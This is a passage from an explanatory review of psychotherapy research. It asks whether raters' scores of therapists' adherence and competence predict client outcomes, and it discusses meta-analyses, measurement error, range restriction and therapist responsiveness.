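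Comparisons between therapists can also mislead, because those who apply techniques skilfully may be warmer or more persuasive too. Power and colleagues cite evidence that differences in therapists' results come more from interpersonal skills and attitudes than from technique. They think grouped analyses control better for these interpersonal differences.

Nobody yet knows whether the link between competence and outcome disappears once the analysis accounts for grouping. The grouped average of 0.03 in the table comes from seven studies, and its interval includes 0.17. The grouped and ordinary averages also come from different sets of studies, not from the same data analysed in two ways. Controlling for the alliance could by itself lower the average, and three of the seven grouped studies did so, compared with four of the 32 ordinary samples. Three of the seven grouped studies also had a high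 risk of bias.

The results for integrity look strongest but are even less secure. The three grouped studies had about five therapists each, which is very few for an analysis meant to separate therapists from their clients. Three of the four ordinary samples were of people with drug or alcohol problems. Researchers also used the term "integrity" inconsistently. Some combined adherence and competence without calling the result integrity, and some called it integrity without measuring whether the treatment was distinct from others. Power and colleagues call these findings preliminary.

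### Disorders and treatments

Results differ considerably across the studies behind the competence average. Power and colleagues estimate that 78% of the variation in the ordinary results reflects real differences between studies and that the rest is due to chance. The average of 0.17 may therefore describe few of the studies well.

| Group (ordinary analyses of competence) | Samples | Average r | 95% interval |
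|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety disorders | 5 | 0.34 | 0.00 to 0.60 |
| Depression and other mood disorders | 10 | 0.25 | 0.06 to 0.43 |
| Mixed problems | 9 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.33 |
| Trauma | 4 | 0.06 | −0.35 to 0.45 |
| Substance use | 4 | −0.11 | −0.36 to 0.14 |
| Cognitive therapy | 4 | 0.37 | 0.15 to 0.55 |
| CBT | 13 | 0.21 | 0.07 to 0.34 |
| Psychodynamic therapy | 3 | 0.16 | −0.84 to 0.91 |
| Motivational interviewing | 2 | 0.01 | −0.17 to 0.18 |
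| Emotion-focused therapy | 3 | −0.05 | −0.49 to 0.42 |

The differences between disorders and between treatments were both significant overall, although the reviewers did not test any particular pair. Studies of CBT and cognitive therapy mostly covered anxiety and depression, while those of emotion-focused therapy mostly covered trauma, so it is hard to tell whether the disorder or the treatment matters. Power and colleagues lean towards the treatment, suggesting that therapists have to do more things in CBT, and harder ones, so differences in skill show more clearly. For adherence, they found no significant differences between disorders or between treatments.

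The link is best supported in depression. All three reviews that examined adult depression separately found it, though they share some of the same studies. Individual trials also found it. Branson and colleagues describe one by Strunk and others, with 60 depressed patients, in which competence predicted how much symptoms changed from one early session to the next and how severe an evaluator judged them to be at the end of treatment. Huijbers and colleagues cite another, in which Kuyken and Tsivrikos had an expert evaluate recordings from 18 CBT therapists who treated 69 patients. The patients of the more competent therapists did better.

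Trials for anxiety have had conflicting results. Branson and colleagues report that competence explained 48% of the variance in outcomes in a study of social anxiety disorder by Ginzburg and others, but that Huppert and others found no effect of competence in a trial for panic disorder. The average of 0.34 is very uncertain because the results are so far apart and there are only five samples.

### Why two reviews of similar evidence disagree

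Webb and colleagues found no overall link between therapists' ratings and how much their clients improved. Power and colleagues conclude that competence is associated with better outcomes, and they support guidelines that require therapists to demonstrate competence.

Part of their explanation is that measurement has improved. Some of the early studies had no validated measure of adherence or competence and used stand-ins, such as the number of times a psychodynamic therapist offered a certain kind of interpretation. Newer studies use more reliable scales and treatments designed for particular conditions. The reviewers also left out several studies that Webb and colleagues had included. When they put nine of those results back, the average for adherence moved from 0.06 to 0.05 and the average for competence stayed at 0.17, so the change since 2010 comes mainly from the studies they added.

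They also compare integrity with other factors by how much of the variance in outcomes each explains. The grouped correlation for integrity, 0.23, explains about 5.3%. This is close to the figures they quote for factors that most therapists consider vital, such as the alliance (7.7%), the therapist's empathy (7.8%) and positive regard for the client (3.1%). They add that competence in treating anxiety explains more than any of these, at 11.6%.

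The general point is reasonable, because no single feature of therapy predicts outcomes strongly. But the comparison sets the highest fidelity figures, which come from three and five samples, against overall averages from other fields. A correlation of 0.17 for competence explains 2.9% of the variance in outcomes, and the grouped correlation of 0.03 explains about 0.1%. Adherence explains less than 0.5% by either method. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* reviewed trials of humanistic therapies against other treatments and found that adherence did not affect which therapy did better.

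### Ordinary clinics

Many of the pooled studies were trials, in which researchers select and supervise therapists closely. Branson and colleagues followed 43 CBT trainees in five services of the English national programme, and 1,247 of their patients. Each trainee submitted three recordings over the year, which experienced therapists rated on the CTS-R. The average scores were 35.5, 39.0 and 37.5, close to the pass mark of 36, so many of the trainees were not yet competent by the scale's standard.

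About two thirds of the patients improved in depression or anxiety by more than measurement error could explain. There was little sign of a general association between a trainee's competence and how patients did. But more patients of the most competent trainees reliably improved in anxiety than chance would predict, and more patients of the least competent trainees reliably got worse.

That result is intuitive, and it would suit a service that mainly wants to catch its worst therapists, but it rests on very few people. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* (Dagnan, Thompson and colleagues, 2024) describes the two groups as the top and bottom 10%, or about four therapists each. With average caseloads, four therapists would have seen about 116 patients, and at the overall deterioration rate, five or six of those patients would have deteriorated anyway. One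 unusually bad therapist, or one with unusually ill patients, could account for the excess.

In the Stockholm study, *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, competence scores came from the role-plays, so easy clients could not inflate them. Of the 29 therapists tested, 23 went on to treat 85 patients. The patients improved a lot on average, but neither adherence nor competence was meaningfully associated with how much they improved.

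This is weaker evidence against a link than it sounds. Even if all the patients' outcomes had been independent, a study of 85 people would detect a true correlation of 0.17 only about a third of the time. Each therapist had fewer than four patients on average, which makes it even harder to separate a therapist's skill from chance. Patients' ratings of the alliance did not predict their outcomes in this study either, although the researchers cite a meta-analysis of 72 CBT studies which found that better alliances generally go with better outcomes.

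Other recent studies have mostly found no link either. Huijbers and colleagues compared 15 teachers of mindfulness-based cognitive therapy, a group course meant to prevent depression from returning. Trained assessors watched two to four randomly chosen sessions by each teacher. Among 241 patients, the teacher's competence was unrelated to symptoms after the course, relapse over the following 15 months, or the number of sessions attended. *Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal Behaviors in Sessions, Therapist Competence* (2025), a study of CBT, found no significant association between raters' competence scores and patients' interpersonal problems after treatment.

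Dagnan and colleagues examined two treatments for depression in adults with intellectual disabilities and found no overall effect of therapy quality. However, the link between quality and outcome seemed to run in opposite directions in the two treatments. They take this to mean that high quality helped in behavioural activation but not in guided self-help. But higher scores on their depression scale normally mean worse symptoms, so their coefficients suggest the reverse. The analysis was unplanned and the result only just reached significance, so it is best treated as a lead for further research.

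Some researchers think the scales are at fault. A project at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland, due to run until 2028, is developing a new competence test based on research into how therapy produces change. The team expects the new test to detect the link between competence and outcome, according to its protocol, *A process-based competence evaluation for evidence-based dissemination (PROCEED)*.

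### How much do therapists differ in their results?

Some therapists get better results than others, so a rating could in principle tell the good ones from the bad. Power and colleagues cite an estimate that about 5% of the variance in clients' outcomes comes from differences between therapists. In Stockholm the share ranged from 1% to 19% depending on the questionnaire, with very wide margins of error.

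A 5% share of the variance in client outcomes is more important than it looks, because it means that therapists' average results have a standard deviation of √0.05, or about 0.22 standard deviations of client outcome. The clients of a therapist one standard deviation above average would finish about 0.45 standard deviations better off than those of a therapist one below, a difference that affects hundreds of people over a career.

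The same figure puts a ceiling on what a therapist's score can achieve. A score that belongs to the therapist, such as an examination mark, is identical for all of his or her clients, so it can't predict why one of them recovers and another does not. It can only predict the part of the outcome that differs between therapists. Its correlation with individual clients' outcomes therefore cannot exceed the square root of that part:

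r<sub>max</sub> = √s = √0.05 ≈ 0.22

If therapists account for about 5% of the variation in client outcomes in these studies, a correlation of 0.17 between a therapist's rating and client outcomes would explain more than half of the differences between therapists' results (0.17² ÷ 0.05 = 58%). That would be remarkable for a noisy measure. A correlation of 0.03 would explain about 2%.

Correlations above 0.22, such as the 0.34 for anxiety, need another explanation. Therapists may differ more in those studies. Or, since raters usually scored the client's own sessions, part of the correlation may come from differences between clients of the same therapist. If Ginzburg and others' 48% refers to individual patients' outcomes, it is so far above the ceiling that differences in therapists' general skill can hardly explain all of it.

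### Alliance and empathy

On average, the alliance and the therapist's empathy predict outcomes better than competence does. Power and colleagues quote shares of variance for them that correspond to correlations of about 0.28 each. For CBT alone, the meta-analysis of 72 studies found a correlation of 0.20 for the alliance, close to the 0.21 for competence.

It matters here who does the rating. Fluckiger (2018), the source of the overall alliance figure, covers research published between 1978 and 2017 and includes ratings from more than one point of view. But its example questionnaire items are ones only the client could answer, such as "My therapist and I respect each other". Researchers also often ask clients about their therapist's empathy.

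Client ratings could be better predictors because clients know things an observer can't hear. A remark that sounds clumsy on a recording may have been exactly what the client needed, and a client may feel judged by a therapist who sounds kind. But the same client often fills in the symptom questionnaire. Someone who is cheerful that day may rate both the therapist and their symptoms favorably, and someone who is already recovering has reason to think well of the therapist. Either would raise the correlation even if the alliance hadn't helped. In the review by Power and colleagues, outsiders scored competence, and where a study offered a choice of outcomes, the reviewers preferred an independent or clinician's assessment to the client's own report. The gap between 0.17 and 0.28 is therefore not a fair measure of how much more the relationship matters than technique.

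Competence and the therapeutic alliance overlap. Webb and colleagues found a weaker link between competence and outcome in studies that controlled for the alliance. In the ordinary samples that Power and colleagues pooled, the correlation averaged 0.19 in those that didn't control for the alliance and −0.01 in those that did, though only four did and the difference was not significant. If the effect is real, there are two possible explanations. Raters may give high competence scores to therapists whose clients already like them, in which case the improvement comes from the alliance rather than from competence. Or skilful therapy may help partly by building the alliance, in which case controlling for the alliance removes some of the benefit of competence. We can't tell from these studies which explanation is right.

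### What would choosing by score gain?

Variance explained is hard to relate to a decision. People often use ratings to pick the best of several candidates, such as therapists applying for a job or alternative responses from a chatbot. If someone picks the highest-rated of 16 sessions, each with a different client, how much better than average should that client's outcome be?

If the scores follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), the highest of 16 lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If scores and outcomes are jointly normal, the expected outcome rises by r standard deviations for each standard deviation of score. The expected gain is then

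gain = 1.77 × r

in standard deviations of outcome.

| Correlation used | r | Variance explained | Expected gain from best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence, Webb and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.04% | 0.04 SD |
| Competence, grouped, Power and colleagues | 0.03 | 0.1% | 0.05 SD |
| Competence, Webb and colleagues | 0.07 | 0.5% | 0.12 SD |
| Adherence in young people, Collyer and colleagues | 0.096 | 0.9% | 0.17 SD |
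| Competence, ordinary, Power and colleagues | 0.17 | 2.9% | 0.30 SD |
| Competence in depression, Power and colleagues | 0.25 | 6.3% | 0.44 SD |

After treatment, the Stockholm patients' scores on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27, had a standard deviation of about 5.7. The client from the best-scored session would be expected to finish about 1.7 points better than average if the correlation were 0.17, and 0.3 points better if it were 0.03. Branson and colleagues counted an individual patient as reliably better or worse only if their score changed by at least 3 points.

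The choice would also often be wrong. At 0.17, the client from the best-scored session has about a 62% chance of doing better than the typical client, compared with 50% for a session picked at random. At 0.03, the chance is 52%.

If therapists account for 5% of the variance in outcomes, a service that knew the true average results of 16 therapists and hired the best would gain about 0.40 standard deviations per client. That is the most it could gain by hiring on session ratings, and realistic ratings would gain it less. Part of the 0.17 probably comes from clients who made their sessions go well, and a service that hires the therapist will have different clients.

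## Could study flaws hide a stronger link?

Study flaws probably hide a stronger link between competence and client outcomes, but not a much stronger one. Most studies use noisy ratings of a few therapists whom researchers chose and supervised. Noise and similarity between therapists both push a correlation towards zero. For these reasons, Power and colleagues argue that the true links may be stronger than their average correlations of 0.17 for competence and 0.06 for adherence, particularly in ordinary clinics. But other flaws can push the correlation up, because a client who is getting better can make a therapist look skilful.

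### Noisy ratings

Researchers can't observe a therapist's competence or a client's improvement directly. They have a rater's score and, usually, a questionnaire, and random error in either one lowers the correlation. This effect is called attenuation. How much is lost depends on reliability, the share of the variance in a measure that isn't error:

r<sub>observed</sub> = r<sub>true</sub> × √(R<sub>rating</sub> × R<sub>outcome</sub>)

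If the true correlation were 0.30, the reliability of the ratings 0.59 (the early figure for the CTRS) and the reliability of the outcome measure 0.85, the observed correlation would be 0.30 × √(0.59 × 0.85), or 0.21. Noise would reduce the correlation by almost a third. It could remove nearly all of the correlation only if the ratings' reliability were close to zero.

The formula estimates the link that a perfectly consistent version of the same scale would show. It can't correct for a scale that gives high scores for the wrong skills. *Therapist competence, therapy quality, and therapist training* treats unproven validity as an even harder problem than disagreement between raters.

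Better agreement between raters has not always revealed a link, either. *Investigating the Relationship Between Therapist Competence and Patient Outcome* (Power, 2021) reported very high agreement in a study of 80 people receiving guided self-help for anxiety, but competence did not predict how quickly their anxiety fell. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

### Therapists who are too alike

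Researchers try to make the therapists in a trial similar. In *The Temporal Relation of Adherence and Alliance to Symptom Change* (Feeley, DeRubeis and Gelfand, 1999), the four therapists had six months of intensive training in cognitive therapy before seeing a study patient, then supervision twice a week for most of the study. This is good practice when comparing treatments, but similar therapists make it harder to find out whether competence matters, just as a study of professional basketball players would understate how much height helps.

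The statistical name for the problem is range restriction. Let u be the spread of competence among a study's therapists divided by the spread among therapists in general. If the study selects on competence alone, the correlation becomes

r<sub>restricted</sub> = u × r ÷ √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

If selection and supervision cut the spread to 60% of its original size (u = 0.6), a true correlation of 0.30 falls to 0.18 ÷ √(1 − 0.09 + 0.0324), or 0.19, before accounting for noise.

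The ratings also become less reliable, because the real differences shrink and the raters' errors don't. With a reliability of 0.59, real differences make up 0.59 of the variance and error makes up 0.41. Cutting the spread to 60% multiplies the real part by 0.6², which leaves 0.21. The reliability is now 0.21 ÷ (0.21 + 0.41), or 0.34. Putting this into the attenuation formula gives

r<sub>observed</sub> = 0.19 × √(0.34 × 0.85) ≈ 0.10

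A true correlation of 0.30 would look like 0.10, and competence would seem to explain 1% of the variance in outcomes instead of 9%.

This example's assumptions are quite pessimistic. Nobody has established that trials cut the spread to 60%, and rater reliability in trials is usually higher than 0.34. Feeley's team got reliabilities between 0.57 and 0.75 by averaging two raters, and the average across published studies is 0.82. Those figures mostly come from samples where the spread is already restricted, so they don't need to be lowered again to account for it. With a reliability of 0.82 instead of 0.34, the true correlation of 0.30 would appear as 0.15.

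The same formulas can run backwards, from a published average to the true correlation that would produce it.

| Published average | Observed r | Corrected for noise only | Noise and u = 0.6, reliability 0.82 | Noise and u = 0.6, reliability 0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence, ordinary analyses | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Adherence, ordinary analyses | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Competence, grouped by therapist | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

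The correlation of 0.48 is hard to believe. If competence is a lasting quality of the therapist, a true correlation that high means that therapists account for at least 20% of the variance in measured outcomes (0.48² × 0.85). Power and colleagues quote an estimate of about 5%. Even a correlation of 0.33 would require 9%. This limit might not apply if a therapist's competence varies from client to client, but then some of the variation may come from the clients. For adherence, and for competence in the grouped analyses, the link remains small even after generous corrections.

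One trial shows that careful selection doesn't always hide the link. Ginzburg, Bohn and colleagues (2012), in *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder*, found an unusually strong link in a multicentre trial that used a scale written for that treatment, two rated sessions per patient and separate assessors to judge outcomes.

### Few sessions, few therapists

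The studies that Power and colleagues reviewed differed widely in the share of sessions that raters scored. The average was 32%, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points, so many studies must have rated far fewer sessions than average and some nearly all of them.

Rating only a third of the sessions loses little. If a therapy lasts 15 sessions and competence varies as much from session to session as it does between one client's therapy and another's, the average of five randomly chosen sessions would correlate at 0.94 with the average of all 15. A single session would correlate at only 0.73. Studies that rate one session per client would therefore underestimate any correlation with competence by about a quarter, in addition to what they lose from disagreement between raters.

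Sessions do seem to vary this much. In *Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal Behaviors in Sessions, Therapist Competence*, raters scored every fourth session of CBT for depression. Therapists' scoring above their usual level with a client did not predict a better score at the next rated session. In Ohio State University's *Therapist Competence Matters* (2010), the psychologist Daniel Strunk observed that even highly trained therapists got below-average scores fairly often.

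It is less clear whether the share of sessions rated explains why studies disagree. Power reported in his thesis that this share significantly influenced the strength of the links, but the published version of the review lists only disorder, type of treatment and year of publication as influences. The pooled averages also changed slightly between the two versions, so the thesis finding deserves little weight.

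Having few therapists causes a different problem, which is that each study's estimate is imprecise. The average sample in the review had 90 patients and 16 therapists. If therapists' average ratings and average results truly correlate at 0.30, 95% of studies with 16 therapists would find a correlation between −0.23 and 0.69. A single study could easily miss the link, but the underestimates and overestimates should roughly cancel when a meta-analysis pools the studies.

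Chance overestimates and underestimates cancel out only if researchers publish both. *A randomized controlled dismantling trial of post-workshop consultation strategies* cites a pilot study of a therapy for post-traumatic stress, in which competence in the first session correlated at 0.79 with veterans' improvement. The reported p-value of 0.02 implies about eight patients. With eight patients, a correlation must reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant, so any significant correlation from a study this small is likely to be far too high.

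### Clients who make therapists look good

Competence could correlate with outcome without doing anything, if cooperative clients both make their therapists look skilful and recover more often.

The *Relationships* study, from a clinic in Mainz, Germany, measured this influence in 114 patients. Raters scored the therapist's competence and the patient's behaviour, such as whether the patient showed interest, spoke openly and was friendly to the therapist. The two scores correlated at 0.47 across patients. In sessions where a patient behaved better than usual, the therapist also tended to score higher than usual, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.49.

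*Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal Behaviors in Sessions, Therapist Competence* also cites research on hypochondriasis in which client behaviour explained up to 13% of the variance in outcomes, a correlation of 0.36. If client behaviour were the only thing connecting competence ratings to outcomes, the correlation between them would be

0.47 × 0.36 ≈ 0.17

That equals the pooled figure for competence, but only by coincidence, since the two numbers come from different disorders and 13% is the top of the range. In the Mainz study, the raters' scores for client behaviour did not predict interpersonal problems after treatment. Still, the calculation shows that client behaviour has enough influence to produce the whole pooled figure.

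If skilful therapists bring out the cooperation, they might deserve the credit. The Mainz data give some reason to doubt that they do. In the trial, half the therapists, chosen at random, received written feedback on their competence, and from the fifth session on they scored between 0.55 and 0.88 standard deviations higher than the others. Yet the two groups' clients had almost the same behaviour scores. However, the raters knew which therapists had received feedback, which may have inflated the difference in competence scores.

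Another possibility is that therapist and client had little influence on each other. The same raters scored both, so a rater who enjoyed a session could have given both higher scores. An earlier study of 85 patients with agoraphobia and panic disorder took the two measurements further apart and found no significant correlation between client behaviour in session 1 and therapist competence in session 6. The Mainz researchers likewise found that neither person's score predicted the other's score four sessions later.

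Difficult clients can hide a real link as well as create a false one. In a small study of interpersonal psychotherapy, supervisors gave lower competence ratings to therapists whose clients were hostile, impatient or defensive. This would inflate the correlation if those clients also did badly. But scoring rules that give extra credit for coping with difficult clients, as the CTS-R's do, can have the opposite effect, because a rater who gives too much credit will give high scores to therapists whose clients then do poorly.

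Clinics can also hide a link by sending the hardest cases to the best therapists. Strunk recommends that, if his results hold up, clinics assign depressed clients who are also very anxious, or whose depression began early in life, to the highest-rated therapists. A clinic that did this might find that its best therapists had only average results.

### Does the skill come before the improvement?

A client's improvement can also raise the rating. A client whose depression has lifted is easier to work with, so a late session may look skilful because the therapy has already succeeded. The pooled averages are vulnerable to this problem because, when a study reported ratings from several points in treatment, Power and colleagues used the one closest to the end.

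Feeley and colleagues separated the two directions of influence by dividing each patient's improvement into the change before the rated session and the change after it. Their 25 patients with major depression had up to 20 sessions of cognitive therapy over 12 weeks, and about half also took an antidepressant. The patients filled in the Beck Depression Inventory, a symptom questionnaire, before every session. Two trained students rated each recording without knowing the session number or how the patient fared.

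The researchers then tested whether ratings of session 2 predicted later symptom change, and whether earlier symptom change predicted ratings of later sessions. They adjusted each change score for symptoms at the start of the period it covered. Timing matters because patients had already made 81% of their average improvement by weeks 7 to 9.

| What raters scored | Session 2 rating and later improvement | Earlier improvement and rating in weeks 7–9 | Earlier improvement and rating in weeks 10–12 |
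|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete, problem-focused techniques | 0.39 | 0.14 | −0.22 |
| More abstract discussion of beliefs and therapy | 0.06 | 0.04 | −0.11 |
| Supportive manner | −0.07 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Alliance | −0.27 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

Therapists who used more of the concrete techniques in session 2 had patients who improved more afterwards, which agrees with an earlier study by two of the same researchers. If anything, a stronger therapeutic alliance followed improvement. So adherence to some techniques may matter even though total adherence scores barely correlate with outcome, because the total averages useful techniques with useless ones.

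The result is fragile, though. The researchers used a one-sided test, which is defensible because they were testing a prediction from their earlier study. The result is significant on that test, but the two-sided 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 0.68, which includes zero.

The trial by Strunk and others, in which competence predicted improvement from one early session to the next, used a similar design. According to Ohio State University, two researchers rated videotapes of each patient's first four sessions, and only six therapists treated the patients between them. After 16 weeks the link was weaker, and significant on only one of two measures of depression. The link was stronger among anxious patients and those whose depression began early, so studies that mostly enrol straightforward cases may understate how much competence matters for patients like these.

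*The Temporal Associations of Therapeutic Alliance and Manual Adherence*, one of the larger studies, followed 98 depressed adults through 22 weeks of CBT and found no significant association between adherence and either earlier or later change in depression. But the therapists rated their own adherence, so the study is not a close test of what independent raters would find.

Predicting later change rules out the simplest kind of reverse causation, but not other explanations. Feeley and colleagues acknowledge that some patients may both make it easy to use concrete techniques and be likely to recover. Momentum from earlier improvement is another possible explanation. Two patients can have the same symptom score at session 2 even though one has improved quickly and the other hasn't changed. The one who has improved may be livelier in the session and go on improving, and adjusting for the current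 score doesn't remove that difference.

The method can also understate the benefit of good therapy. It leaves out any improvement that good work in session 1 has already produced, and it counts good work after the rated session only if the early rating predicts it.

### Do ordinary clinics show a stronger link?

If trials hide the link by making therapists alike, the link should be stronger in routine care, where therapists vary more. The results mostly go against this. Huijbers and colleagues report that Kuyken and Tsivrikos found a link, but Branson and colleagues found no general link among their English trainees, and *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* found none in Stockholm.

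The Stockholm study was too small to provide much evidence, but the English one is harder to dismiss. If therapists account for 5% of the variance in outcomes and their scores correlate at 0.17 with individual patients' outcomes, then with 29 patients per trainee, the correlation between trainees' scores and their average results should be about 0.59. A study of 43 trainees would almost always detect a correlation that large. If the correlation with individual outcomes were 0.10, the study would have detected it about 63% of the time. The English study is therefore decent evidence against a strong link, at least for CTS-R scores based on three recordings submitted by the trainees themselves.

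Defenders can reply that these were trainees on the same course, so they were not typical of routine care. If most of the trainees were similarly competent, an effect might appear only when comparing the most and least competent, but those two groups were too small to show whether it did.

Therapists' scores may not vary more in ordinary clinics than in trials. In Stockholm, CTS-R totals ranged from 28 to 54, with a standard deviation of about 0.54 points per item, compared with between 0.51 and 0.66 in the Mainz trial. The comparison is rough, because the scales differed and the Stockholm scores came from role-plays with a standard client, which removes one source of variation. Still, these figures don't show the large difference in spread that the worked example assumes.

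A decisive study would need many therapists of widely differing ability and randomly assigned clients. Power and colleagues also call for large samples from routine care, analyses that account for who treated whom, results with and without adjustment for the alliance, and longer follow-up. Researchers could rate each therapist on sessions with other clients, so that a client's cooperation or improvement couldn't raise the score used to predict that client's recovery. These ratings would miss any particular skill the therapist has with that client.

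Such a study would have to be much larger than usual. If therapists account for 5% of the variance in outcomes and the observed correlation is 0.10, a study of 100 therapists with 20 clients each would detect the link about nine times in ten. A study the size of the average sample in the review, with 16 therapists and about six clients each, would detect it about one time in eight. For the larger study, two raters each scoring five sessions per therapist would have to produce 1,000 ratings of full sessions.

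## Can closer adherence make therapy worse?

Closer adherence probably can make therapy worse when a therapist keeps pressing a technique on a client who is rejecting it, but the direct evidence comes from a few small studies. More generally, clients need different amounts of any technique. The corrections for noise and range restriction assume that outcomes rise with ratings in a straight line. If good therapists give each client the right amount, outcomes may not follow that pattern, even when the technique is essential.

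### Why an essential ingredient may not predict outcome

Researchers often test a therapy technique as if it were a drug, expecting that if it works, clients who get more of it will improve more. Stiles and Shapiro (1994), in *Disabuse of the Drug Metaphor*, ran this kind of test with 39 clients, most of them depressed. They measured five aspects of what was said in therapy that theory suggested should matter, but did not find the expected correlations with how fast the clients' symptoms fell on three scales.

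Stiles, Honos-Webb and Surko (1998), in *Responsiveness in Psychotherapy*, explain such results by responsiveness, the way therapists and clients adjust what they do as the situation unfolds. They contrast it with "ballistic" action, which continues without adjusting, as when a novice blurts out a phrase from the manual without noticing the client's state. In one of their examples, a therapist tells a young woman with anorexia that her mother's staying away from home resembles her own refusal to eat. The client goes silent and then changes the subject. After some fumbling, the therapist softens the interpretation and agrees that nobody should expect a student to run a household.

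To illustrate the effect on correlations, suppose three clients need 2, 5 and 8 doses of help testing their self-critical thoughts. A client who gets exactly the right number improves by 12 points, and each dose too few or too many reduces that improvement by 2 points.

| Doses needed | Matched to need | Hardest cases under-treated | Same for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 doses, improves 12 | 2 doses, improves 12 | 5 doses, improves 6 |
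| 5 | 5 doses, improves 12 | 4 doses, improves 10 | 5 doses, improves 12 |
| 8 | 8 doses, improves 12 | 6 doses, improves 8 | 5 doses, improves 6 |

When the therapist matches doses to needs, everyone improves equally, so the number of doses doesn't predict improvement, even though the client who needed 8 doses would have gained nothing from 2. In a real study, other things would affect improvement too, and the correlation would be zero apart from chance.

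In the next column, the therapist gives more help to clients who need more, but the increase is too small. The clients who got the most help improved least, so the correlation between help and improvement is −1. A researcher might conclude that the technique does harm, although one more dose would have helped two of the three clients. Kramer and Stiles (2015) give a realistic example in *The Responsiveness Problem in Psychotherapy*. Psychodynamic therapists may have to repeat and rephrase their interpretations for clients with little insight, and those clients may still do worse than others.

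The last column shows a therapist who gives every client 5 doses. He delivers 15 in total, as many as the therapist who matched doses to clients, but his clients improve by an average of 8 points instead of 12. He would still get full marks on a scale that measured only whether each client received 5 doses.

A short formula covers the cases in which nobody gets too much. Let b be the benefit of one more dose to a client who is still short, and a the improvement of a client who has had enough:

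improvement = a − b × (need − dose)

The covariance, which always has the same sign as the correlation, is then

Cov(dose, improvement) = b × (Var(dose) − Cov(dose, need))

If therapists ignore need, the last term is zero and the correlation is positive. If they match doses to need perfectly, the two terms in the bracket cancel and the correlation is zero. If they give needier clients more but still too little, the last term is larger and the correlation is negative. The value of a dose, b, is the same in all three cases.

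Positive correlations are also hard to interpret. If three clients each needed 8 doses of a technique and got 2, 5 and 8, the correlation between dose and outcome would be 1. As Stiles and colleagues point out, this would reflect how far the clients' doses fell short of what they needed, not how important the technique is.

### How much does responsiveness explain?

Therapists seem to adjust their techniques to their clients. Stiles and colleagues describe a study by Hardy and others of two manual-based treatments for depression. Therapists worked more on feelings and relationships with clients who tended to get over-involved with other people, and the CBT therapists used more cognitive and behavioural techniques with clients who kept their distance. The two kinds of client had roughly equal outcomes. The pattern is similar for treatment length. Kramer and Stiles cite four studies of ordinary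 services in which clients had similar outcomes however long they stayed, perhaps because they tended to leave once they felt well enough.

This makes responsiveness a plausible reason for weak correlations, but it may not be the main one. Sechrest (1994), in *Recipes for Psychotherapy*, objected that Stiles and Shapiro had paid too little attention to statistical power and had not analysed their measures jointly. Stiles (1994), in *Drugs, Recipes, Babies, Bathwater, and Psychotherapy Process Outcome Relations*, replied that a joint analysis gave no better result. That doesn't resolve the objection about power, because a study of 39 clients would detect a true correlation of 0.30 less than half the time.

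Hayes and colleagues (1996), in *The Study of Change in Psychotherapy*, argued for a different reason that the test was unfair to the method: the five measures had too little grounding in theory and earlier research to justify expecting a correlation. They also described research programmes in which correlations had helped improve treatments.

Another weakness of the argument is that it can explain a positive, zero or negative correlation, so no single correlation can count against it. Stiles and colleagues accept that the argument only partly justifies clinicians' belief in their techniques, and that other methods are needed to show that a technique matters.

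One such method would be to measure each client's needs and adjust for them, if anyone could measure them well. Another would be to assign doses at random, so that dose no longer depends on need, but therapists may then compensate in other ways. In experiments that Stiles and colleagues cite, interviewers used four contrasting styles with mothers whose children had been referred to a clinic. The interviewers and mothers adjusted to each other, and all four styles drew out very similar amounts of information and feeling.

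Kramer and Stiles repeat the point, made in a 2009 paper by Stiles, that responsiveness also undermines randomised trials. Therapists in both arms change what they do when they notice clients struggling, which tends to even out the results. Researchers can still use a trial to find out whether clients offered one treatment do better than clients offered another, but they can't attribute the difference, or the lack of one, to a fixed set of techniques.

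### When therapists respond to trouble with more technique

The best-known evidence that technique can backfire comes from Castonguay, Goldfried and colleagues (1996), in *Predicting the Effect of Cognitive Therapy for Depression*. They studied 30 depressed clients of four therapists. Half of the clients also took an antidepressant. For each client, the researchers picked one session at random from the fourth to the seventh, and coders read three ten-minute segments of it. The coders counted statements in which the therapist linked one part of the client's life to another, such as "When you think of yourself as a failure, you become depressed."

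Clients who heard more of these statements scored worse after treatment on the Hamilton scale, an interviewer's rating of depression. The correlation was 0.44, adjusted for initial severity and type of treatment. Other observers had rated the alliance in the same sessions, and a better alliance was correlated with lower Hamilton scores (−0.59). Once the researchers controlled for the alliance, the number of statements no longer significantly predicted depression.

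They then read the 15 sessions with the most such statements. Nine had below-average alliance scores, and in eight of those the therapist stressed the role of the client's thoughts while the client disagreed or held back. One client, who had seen her husband driving with another woman, was very upset and wanted to talk about it. Her therapist kept trying to fit the event into a sequence of situation, thought and emotion, and explained the model again each time she returned to her distress. In two of the eight sessions, the therapist treated strain in the relationship, such as the client's hostility towards the therapist, as a product of distorted thinking.

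These therapists were following their treatment manual. Castonguay and colleagues report that its guidelines for handling apathy or opposition were to challenge the client's distorted views of the therapy. In the six sessions with a good alliance, therapists also focused on beliefs, but the clients joined in examining them. Five of those six sessions dealt with the effects of the client's own actions as well, compared with one of the nine.

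The transcripts are more persuasive than the correlation. With 30 clients, the 95% interval around 0.44 runs from about 0.08 to 0.70. The researchers tested the count against three outcome measures at two points in treatment, and only one of the six results was significant. By the middle of treatment, clients had made nearly 90% of their improvement, yet the count had almost no correlation with how depressed they were at that point (0.07 on both depression scales). If the statements were doing harm, some of it would probably have shown by then.

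Reverse causation is also possible, because the analysis adjusted for severity before treatment but not for progress up to the rated session. Therapists may have explained the model more often to clients who weren't improving. That would produce the negative correlation in the table's middle column even if the extra explanation did no harm. A direct test of whether technique mattered more when the alliance was poor was not significant (p = 0.13), but the sample was too small for that to mean much.

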